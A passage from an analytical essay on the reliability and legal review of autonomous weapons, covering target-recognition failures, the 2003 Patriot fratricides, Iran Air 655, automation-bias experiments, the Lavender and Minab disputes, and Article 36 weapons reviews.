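In one of Shaya's experiments, improving the recognition of some targets made the recognition of others worse. The networks learned 40 vehicle types from radar pictures taken at one angle, then correctly named 22.4% of pictures taken at an angle 45 degrees steeper. Shaya then replaced half the training pictures of 30 types with pictures at the steeper angle. Accuracy rose to 68.6% on those 30 types but fell to 9.0% on the other ten, and the networks mislabeled nearly 90% of the pictures of those ten as one of the 30. Somebody who tested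 only the 30 improved types would call the change a success, even though the other ten might include a school bus on a battlefield.

### Interaction with other automated systems

Two systems that each work well alone can fail when used together. On April 2, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The false track probably came from electromagnetic interference, possibly because the army had arranged its radars unusually. The crew brought the battery to readiness without realising that it would then fire, because it was in automatic mode. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Scharre reports that investigators never established why the interceptor had locked on to that aircraft. A week earlier, a US F-16 had destroyed a Patriot radar that was tracking it.

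All these systems belonged to one country, whose engineers could have tested them side by side. Nobody can do that with an enemy's weapons, because armies keep their software secret.

Scharre uses such cases to support a broader argument from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody has mapped. If the system is also "tightly coupled", one failure sets off the next before people can step in. Perrow called the resulting disasters "normal accidents", meaning that they are rare but will happen eventually. The standard example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, caused by the combination of a leaky seal, a closed valve and a valve that stuck open. Several automatic safety devices came on within 13 seconds, but the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck valve.

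Military systems must also deal with an opponent and a shortage of time. Scharre draws an analogy with the stock-market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to the official account, a program completed a large sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken hours, because it was set up to sell without regard to price or time. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, driving prices down further. Other researchers dispute this account, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Most analysts agree that automated trading at least made the fall worse.

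Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price drops too fast. War has no regulator to do this. Scharre imagines armed autonomous drones on patrol in a crisis. One fires at a target that would be lawful in wartime, but at a moment when its government wants no shots fired. If the other side's weapons automatically return fire, the two countries could be fighting before any official understands why.

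The analogy with automated trading is useful but loose. Trading programs can send thousands of orders a second, while a drone has to fly to its target and soon runs out of ammunition. But prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon in the 2010 flash crash, whereas a missile strike cannot be reversed. There is no publicly known case of two countries' autonomous weapons escalating a fight in this way, so the argument rests on accidents among friendly forces and on what happened in financial markets.

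Critics also doubt that accidents are as inevitable as Perrow thought. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a rival school of research that points to the excellent safety records of the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. Their crews defer to whoever knows most about a problem and study every failure, and some scholars recommend the same habits for autonomous weapons. The article finds that both schools neglect how armed forces buy and develop software, which is another cause of accidents. These criticisms matter because an accident that is bound to happen eventually could happen next year or in a thousand years. But submarine crews have decades of experience with much the same reactor, while a drone unit may get new software every month and face an enemy trying to make it fail.

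### Why testing cannot close the gap

More testing is the obvious answer, and statistics show how far it can go. Suppose that a weapon fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials to push this chance down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

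To show that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total. Showing a rate below 1 in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

The result holds only for conditions like those of the trials. If the weapon's behaviour depended on season, light, terrain, altitude and the enemy's camouflage, and each came in four varieties, there would be 4^5 = 1,024 combinations. Testing each one 3,000 times would take about three million trials. Testers could skip most of these if they knew which combinations made no difference, but they usually need the trials to find that out.

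Trials cost less in simulation. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025), for example, provides simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather. But a simulation contains only what its developers put into it. Researchers often imitate a half-hidden vehicle by blacking out part of a picture, though *ATRNet-STAR* found that real trees and buildings affect radar images differently. The *ATRNet-STAR* dataset also has gaps, because the drone that collected its images flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain.

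Testing under only one set of conditions can lead an army to buy the wrong product. *SULAND v2* (2026) compares programs that detect landmines in pictures from drones and ground vehicles. The programs ranked differently in familiar and new conditions, and larger models did not consistently handle new conditions better than smaller ones.

Checking an autonomous weapon's code line by line does not rule out unforeseen behaviour. Scharre cites an industry average of 15–50 errors per 1,000 lines, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to 0.1–0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even these lower rates would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody would know which ones. Neural networks are even harder to check because their behaviour depends on millions of numbers that no engineer wrote.

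### One flaw in every weapon

As with the 50 munitions described earlier, an average error rate doesn't show whether weapons fail one at a time or together. Suppose an army makes 500 engagements in one operation and expects an error rate of 1%, or five mistakes. If the errors are independent, there is a 98% chance that the army will make between one and ten. These would be spread along the front and over time, so commanders may notice the first and prevent the rest.

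If every weapon instead has the same flaw, and some combination of light and terrain triggers it in 1% of operations and makes every engagement in them go wrong, the average is still five mistakes per operation. But 99 operations in 100 have no mistakes, and the other has 500.

A shared flaw also undermines the 3/p rule. If an army launches 3,000 munitions on one foggy morning, it has tested for the flaw only once. An army that held 50 separate exercises, each in different conditions, would still have a 60% chance of never seeing the flaw.

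People make mistakes too, sometimes terrible ones, but Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. Armies could try to copy this variety by giving their weapons different software, but that would help only if the programs had different weaknesses. The two networks that Shaya compared both relied on the background, even though they differed in design and earlier training.

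When weapons are used at large scale, even very rare errors can also cause losses. In a few weeks of the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries made 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. But with 60 batteries deployed and 41,000 coalition sorties flown, a Pentagon panel calculated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Measured per observation, the failure was extremely rare.

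### Engineering safeguards

Since engineers cannot rule out every failure, they also try to limit the effects of those that occur. Boulanin and colleagues sort the available measures into three groups: limits on the weapon's targets and its area and time of use, control of its surroundings, and human supervision. They say these measures "reduce or at least compensate for" unpredictability.

Confining a weapon to a set area works best where people know what is in that area. C-RAM, a gun system that protects US bases from rockets and mortar shells, receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and its computer works out the zones in which the gun may fire. Rounds that miss destroy themselves in the air. A speaker told the ICRC meeting in 2016 that there had been no reports of harm to bystanders in 11 years. A town is harder to survey than the sky above a base. A weapon also needs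 working navigation to stay inside its area, and an enemy may jam that navigation.

Time limits reduce the number of wrong targets a weapon can encounter. Scharre compares two weapons that could use the same radar seeker. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar chosen by the launching crew, while the Harpy can search a wide area for hours. The same fault would be more dangerous in the Harpy, even though it can hit only one target. A reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles. However, time limits do little when a weapon needs only seconds to do its damage.

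A fail-safe puts the weapon into a harmless state when something goes wrong, such as by making a munition abandon its dive. But a ship under missile attack is in danger if its gun stops firing. A fail-safe also needs something to trigger it, and the weapon may give no sign of a fault. In Shaya's tests, gaps in the training data led the system to name a different vehicle rather than report "unknown".

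Engineers have therefore begun to build monitors that compare incoming images with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests three such tools, measuring their delay as well as their accuracy, because a drone has little computing power to spare. Shaya suggests a simpler check. The system always has a record of its viewing angle, so it could pass a picture to a human analyst whenever the training data included no pictures from a similar angle. Both methods work only for differences that somebody has thought to measure, and asking an analyst requires a radio link.

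Scharre's preferred safeguard is a person who can stop the weapon, but people do not always notice a failure in time. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) suggests that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm.

Staged testing brings these measures together. An army starts with simulations and empty ranges, moves on to exercises, and then uses the weapon in easy conditions, such as open sea, before harder ones. In 2017, Hall described in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* the joint safety reviews that American weapons, autonomous or not, already had to pass. Each stage can catch errors while they still do little harm. But the last stage is a war against an enemy who took no part in the tests, and success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next,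 as the fall from 97% on open ground to 23% among buildings and trees shows.

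## How well people catch the errors of automated weapons

A supervisor with a veto could in principle prevent most of a weapon's mistakes. In the earlier example of 50 munitions, operators who caught 90% of mistaken dives would cut the expected number of such dives from one to 0.1. But operators will catch far fewer if they have only the same data as the software, or no time to check it. The best evidence comes from air defence, where crews have supervised highly automated weapons in combat for decades.

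### Why a veto can fail

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A confused or distracted crew may well do nothing, which in automatic mode allows the missile to launch.

Operators with plenty of time may still not use their veto because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should make them doubt it. They may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because no alarm sounded. More accurate machines can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. People who have rarely seen a system fail have good reason to trust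 it and little practice in noticing its errors.

Operators can also lose situational awareness, their understanding of what is happening around them. A person who tracks aircraft by hand builds this understanding while working, but a person who watches a machine do it has to catch up when something goes wrong. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, much of it as an army engineering psychologist. It quotes a general who described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert for hours while nothing happens, and a minute is very little time to work out which aircraft are nearby and whether the machine has mistaken one for a missile. An operator who suspects an error needs to consult another radar or call another unit, which takes up some of that minute.

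Operators who rarely control a system themselves lose the skill over months or years. Simulators only partly help, because the extreme situations in which people most need to step in are the hardest to simulate. Armies can make the problem worse by assuming that automated weapons need less skilled crews. After Patriot was first used in combat, in the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army gave it less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley thinks a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control.

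### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the nearby crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

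The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as a missile because the software's criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world when the Patriot crew only needed to worry about those Iraq might have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode all coalition aircraft used, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they had little idea what else was in the air.

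According to the British inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also investigated and found that the crew had followed the existing procedures. The crew decided to fire, but the only two things they could check, the symbol and the aircraft's silence, both wrongly suggested a threat.

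Commanders responded by leaving batteries in automatic mode but keeping their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had checked the target again. This safeguard was in place on April 2, when interference produced the false missile track described earlier. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But in automatic mode, a launcher that is ready and has a target fires without a further order. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in that mode or forgot it under pressure, and the first available launcher fired.

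Hawley explains that the interceptor hit the Navy F/A-18 because this type switches on its own seeker near the expected target, and the seeker found the fighter where a missile should have been. It is less clear how long this crew had to act than in the Tornado's case, though Hawley notes that engagements with ballistic missiles are generally too fast for people to take a direct part. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews in both cases had done what the army had trained them to do.

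The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine did damage. But the board found three shortfalls behind the accidents. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The various air-defence systems did not share information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". And Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews who trusted the software, suited a heavy missile attack better than a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

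When friendly objects far outnumber enemy ones, even excellent software can raise a large share of false alarms. Suppose the software recognises every missile and mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over the war's 41,000 coalition sorties, it will raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms will be false. An operator should therefore doubt any particular alarm, even knowing that the software classifies 99.99% of friendly sorties correctly.

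The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, and calls reliable human supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. The army started teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications, but according to Hawley, similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when crews met situations they had not been trained for.

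A very strict veto has drawbacks too. After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get that permission. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came, and Patriot did not fire again in that campaign. Hawley still supports automatic operation against large salvos.

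### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The data from the ship's combat system were largely right, but the crew misread them.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield also used by military aircraft. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), an operator reported a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because the operator's equipment did not automatically follow the airliner and may still have been pointing at the airfield. One officer called out that the contact might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged this by raising a hand. Other crew members then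 reported that the contact was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner climbing the whole time. The plane was at 12,950 feet when the ship fired its first missile, but one operator remembered a reading of 7,800 feet. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and the first report of a descent came only in the last 20 to 30 seconds. Navy medical staff told the investigators that stress may have caused "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit what they already expect. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

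Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The official report contradicts them. In it, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis did give the right altitude, which can suggest what an aircraft is doing but not who is on board. The chairman also doubted that the false reports of a descent had determined the decision to fire, and recommended that the display show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

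The US military was investigating itself, and the chairman held Iran principally responsible. But the finding about the altitude is more credible because it rests on recorded data and reflects badly on the American crew. A fully automatic ship would also have fired on the airliner, despite having the correct altitude, if its software had been programmed to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings.

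It can also be hard to separate human error from poor design. *Machine Failing* uses the Vincennes and Patriot cases as evidence that flaws in software development contribute to military accidents. It also cites the 2017 collision between the destroyer John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, examines the 2020 shootdown of a Ukrainian airliner by Iranian air defences near Tehran, which Iran blamed on human error.

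### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents reveal little about how often people catch a machine's mistakes, because the catches rarely make the news. Experiments can count both the mistakes people catch and the ones they miss. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from pictures whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each participant did ten rounds with either ten or seven seconds to look. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment randomized whether the advice was right and whether its source was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

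People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch answers after AI advice. Their estimated probability of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. Participants also switched more often in harder rounds and when the advice came from a well-tested source.

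However, the study mainly measured switching, which is not always a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by following advice from a supposedly well-tested source. The study is therefore better evidence about who defers to AI than about how many errors deferring causes.

Kahn and colleagues measured errors more directly in 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When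 the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that. The public sample came from nine countries in 2022, and the cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the public's 52%, though the difference in errors remained after the adjustment.

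Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion a far bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because it probably includes many people who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with. The paper describes the trials as ones in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the 1,592 trials it reports for the public sample are close to the number expected if all the easier rounds with AI advice counted. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, so that number would be about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560.

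The cadets' result is encouraging about people who can see the evidence for themselves, but a Patriot crew is in a worse position. Participants gave their own answer before they got any advice, while the crew that shot down the Tornado saw the machine's label first. No participant had watched empty screens all night or thought that a missile was about to kill them. The experiment also could not test whether people notice a threat when the machine gives no alert.

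Training is only part of the remedy, because designers decide what operators can see. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. ARI wants weapons certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. Hawley's experience supports the point about design, since Patriot's automatic mode gave crews few chances to influence an engagement.

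### Lavender and Minab

Two recent disputes concern how well people check the output of targeting software. Neither involves an autonomous weapon, because people approved the targets.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on Lavender, Israeli software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the software was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

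Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, giving analysts more time might have changed little, because their superiors had already decided how much doubt to tolerate. If the first account is right, the check could hardly work, because being male does not show that someone is a fighter. Israel has not published the records that could settle the question.

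The second dispute is about a missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found at least 123 of the dead were children. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The US military had still not officially accepted responsibility by September, when The Yeshiva World published *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

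Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that they blamed the Iran school strike on flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the US military's targeting software, had recommended the school as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

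These explanations are compatible, since a person may have approved a recommendation that the software made from old data. It is not publicly known who or what first put the school on a target list, what the person who approved the strike saw, or how long that person had to decide. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, says an investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon had not released the investigation's findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

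If old images were the main cause, the strike is weak evidence of automation bias, because a careful officer looking at the same images could have made the same mistake. A check is much more useful when it draws on different information, such as a recent photograph or advice from somebody who knows the town. US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. An AI check could repeat the error unless it has newer or different data.

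### Whether machines could make fewer mistakes

Since people make such mistakes, some argue for giving machines more of the work. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known argument for this in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argues that a robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until it is more certain of its target. It also feels no anger or wish for revenge, can combine data from many sensors quickly, and need not be prone to the scenario fulfilment that Navy medical staff suspected on the Vincennes. Arkin expects machines to break the law of war less often than soldiers do, not to be perfect, and has supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they meet that standard.

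Several governments have made similar arguments in the UN talks. The United States argued in a 2018 paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy that automating the selection and engagement of targets could make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. Russia argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. Both countries develop such weapons and so have an interest in this conclusion, though it may still be correct.

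The Tornado case shows the appeal and the limits of Arkin's argument. The Patriot crew fired because they thought a missile was about to hit them, and waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. An unmanned battery could take the risk of waiting if nothing else were in danger. But Patriot's main job was to protect troops on the ground, and waiting too long would leave them exposed.

Existing evidence supports the argument for some narrow tasks. Aegis tracked the airliner's altitude better than the crew did, and Patriot's automation helped stop missiles that people could not have handled unaided. Both tasks involved measuring how objects move through the air. Deciding whether a man carrying something in a street is a fighter is a different task, and a machine that cannot tell a rifle from a shovel will not do it well just because it does not panic.

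A fair test would give the same scenarios to people working alone, machines working alone, and machines under human supervision. It would count both mistaken attacks and failures to stop real threats, because a weapon could avoid all mistaken attacks by never firing. Independent testers would need to include unfamiliar places and an enemy trying to deceive both the people and the machines. The supervisors should also work at a realistic pace, after hours of routine.

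Such a test would have to be large. If people attacked the wrong target in 1 engagement in 100 and machines in 1 in 200, testers would need about 4,700 independent engagements by people and as many by machines to meet the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Even a test that large would have the limits described earlier.

Fewer errors per strike would not guarantee fewer civilian deaths. If autonomy halved the civilian deaths per strike but led an army to carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. This concern is practical because, according to Kahn and colleagues, AI software was key to how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short time.

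## Legal review before a weapon is used

An operator with a minute to spot a mistake depends on choices other people made years earlier about what the weapon may attack and where. Article 36 of Protocol I requires a legal review when those choices are made. Governments that oppose a new treaty on autonomous weapons have often cited such reviews as evidence that existing law is adequate.

### What Article 36 requires, and of whom

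Article 36 requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the duty begins as soon as a state studies a weapon and extends to human rights and environmental law. "Means" of warfare include equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects an army's ability to attack, and Buchan puts Israel's Lavender software in this category. Sensors and software that are critical to an attack count as part of the weapon, so a lawyer reviewing the loitering munition from the earlier example would have to examine its image recognition as well as its warhead.

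A state that buys a weapon must also review it. In the ICRC manual *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, Lawand (2006) warns buyers not to rely on the seller's opinion or on another state's review. The buyer may plan to use the weapon in a way or place that the seller never considered.

More than 170 states are parties to Protocol I. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on the rest. The United States denies that it does, although its armed forces have reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since before the Protocol existed. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that its weapons are lawful, but has not accepted a customary duty to conduct them. According to a UN transcript, Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, told the UN talks in September 2026 that each state should conduct reviews in line with its own obligations. The ICRC derives a broader duty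 from the Geneva Conventions, which oblige every state to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. Buchan agrees that this obligation requires some review before a weapon enters service, but argues that the review need not start with the first study of the weapon or cover every branch of international law.

Far fewer states review weapons than have promised to. Buchan cites an estimate from *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist, that fewer than 20 countries are known to do so. Even if all of them were parties to the Protocol, they would make up less than an eighth of its parties. The estimate is old and may be too low, because states often keep their reviews secret. According to the United Nations' transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate said in the UN talks that some states outside the Protocol have effective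 review procedures, while some parties have none.

### The steps of a review

No treaty prescribes a method for legal review, but the states that review weapons follow similar steps. Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, outlines them in the *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) on Articles of War, the Lieber Institute's blog.

The reviewer first describes the weapon and its normal or expected use, leaving out possible misuse because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. This description is short for a rifle, but for an autonomous weapon it has to include the surroundings, because software that works over farmland may fail in a town. If an army gets a weapon approved based on tests in one country and then uses it in another, the test results may not apply.

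The reviewer then checks whether a treaty bans or restricts this type of weapon, as treaties do for blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. This step is usually quick because no treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, but software can complicate it. An update that let a loitering munition land beside a road and wait for people to pass might bring the munition under the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

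Reviewers next apply the general prohibitions. A weapon is unlawful if its design causes unnecessary suffering, which depends mostly on the warhead and little on autonomy. It is also unlawful if it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. Many weapons pass this test easily because soldiers need only be able to use them lawfully in some of the expected circumstances. A munition that often mistakes lorries for air-defence vehicles in towns might pass because it works well in the desert.

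Traditional reviews leave commanders to apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions to each attack. Copeland argues that this is not enough when software does part of the targeting, and proposes an additional "functional review". The reviewer would identify which targeting rules apply to each function of the software, set a standard of compliance, and have engineers test the function in realistic scenarios with varied terrain, weather and tactics. The reviewer would then decide how much human control the weapon needs in each setting, and the weapon might pass in some settings but not others.

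The last of Copeland's steps allows a state to add limits from its own policy. US reviews cover similar ground, but according to Buchan they apply only to weapons and weapon systems, not to means of warfare more generally, so they could leave out targeting software such as Maven.

A review can end in approval, refusal or approval with conditions. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" makes conditions part of the duty, because a weapon that is unlawful only in some places needs a rule against using it there. Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it worked. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2015) also suggested writing such conditions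 into a weapon's operating procedures or an army's rules of engagement.

### What the lawyer has to take on trust

Few lawyers can judge a neural network themselves, so they rely on engineers' figures, which may not measure what the legal review needs to establish. Suppose engineers report that a munition classified 98% of 1,000 test objects correctly, and that 100 of those objects were civilian lorries. All 20 errors could have been lorries that the software labelled as air-defence vehicles. The munition would then have misclassified one in five of the lorries, which matters far more to the reviewer than the 98%.

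Buchan writes that when engineers cannot explain a network's answers, good test results "may be more luck than judgement". The ICRC goes further in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), holding that a reviewer can assess an autonomous weapon only if it is understandable, predictable and explainable.

Buchan's word "luck" is too strong for the success of a weapon that has passed thousands of trials in the conditions where the army will use it, and people trust guard dogs on less evidence. But if conditions change, an explanation of that success can help engineers work out whether it will continue. Buchan would put the burden of proof on the engineers. If they cannot satisfy the reviewer, the reviewer should impose strict limits or refuse approval.

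It is also unclear how good a weapon's test results have to be. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a human attacker had a reasonable belief that the target was lawful, and the rules of engagement of at least two states require "reasonable certainty". Neither phrase translates into an error rate. Some lawyers would require an autonomous weapon to do at least as well as a trained person, which testers could measure. A reviewer using Schuller's test of reasonable predictability would still have to decide what counts as reasonable.

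### Reviewing the loitering munition

Suppose engineers have tested the munition in 300 dives over open farmland in clear summer weather, and it dived at the wrong object six times. That is an error rate of 2%, but with so few trials the true rate could be nearly 4% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The army wants to use the munition to search 100 square kilometres, including villages, for two hours.

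The munition has an ordinary explosive warhead and no treaty bans it. It can hit a specific military objective in at least some places, so it is probably not indiscriminate by nature. The reviewer has no evidence about villages, winter or fog, however, and cannot tell from the 300 dives how the munition would behave there. A cautious reviewer might approve it on these conditions:

- The munition may attack only the air-defence vehicles in its approved target profile, and never people.
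- Units may use it only over open farmland, in summer, in daylight and in clear weather.
- Each search may cover at most 4 square kilometres and last at most 15 minutes.
- Soldiers must have inspected the area by drone in the previous 20 minutes and seen no civilians, homes or civilian vehicles.
- An operator must watch the video and be able to stop a dive. If the link fails, the munition must stop searching and disarm itself.
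- A unit may launch at most five munitions at a time, in case they share a flaw.
- Approval covers a single version of the software and lapses after a year. Units must report every dive at a wrong object.

Most of these follow what the ICRC recommends for autonomous weapons in general, which is limits on targets, area, duration, scale and the presence of civilians, as well as supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon. They reduce the product of area and time from 200 square kilometre-hours to one.

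They would also deprive the army of much of what it wanted. An air-defence vehicle can drive out of 4 square kilometres in a few minutes, and an enemy could defeat the munition by jamming the link, a weakness autonomy was supposed to remove. Another reviewer might let the munition continue without a link if soldiers had just found the area empty, and Article 36 does not specify which reviewer is right.

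Conditions are useless if the people launching the weapon do not know them. Buchan notes that participants in a 2023 expert meeting in Sydney wanted users and their legal advisers to understand the circumstances for which a reviewer had approved a weapon. The Patriot officer who brought launchers to ready without realising that they would fire shows how easily such knowledge gets lost under pressure. The conditions also cover only the dangers that the reviewer thought of. These conditions rule out use in fog, but they do not cover an enemy who parks lorries under nets shaped like radar antennas.

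### When an update makes a new weapon

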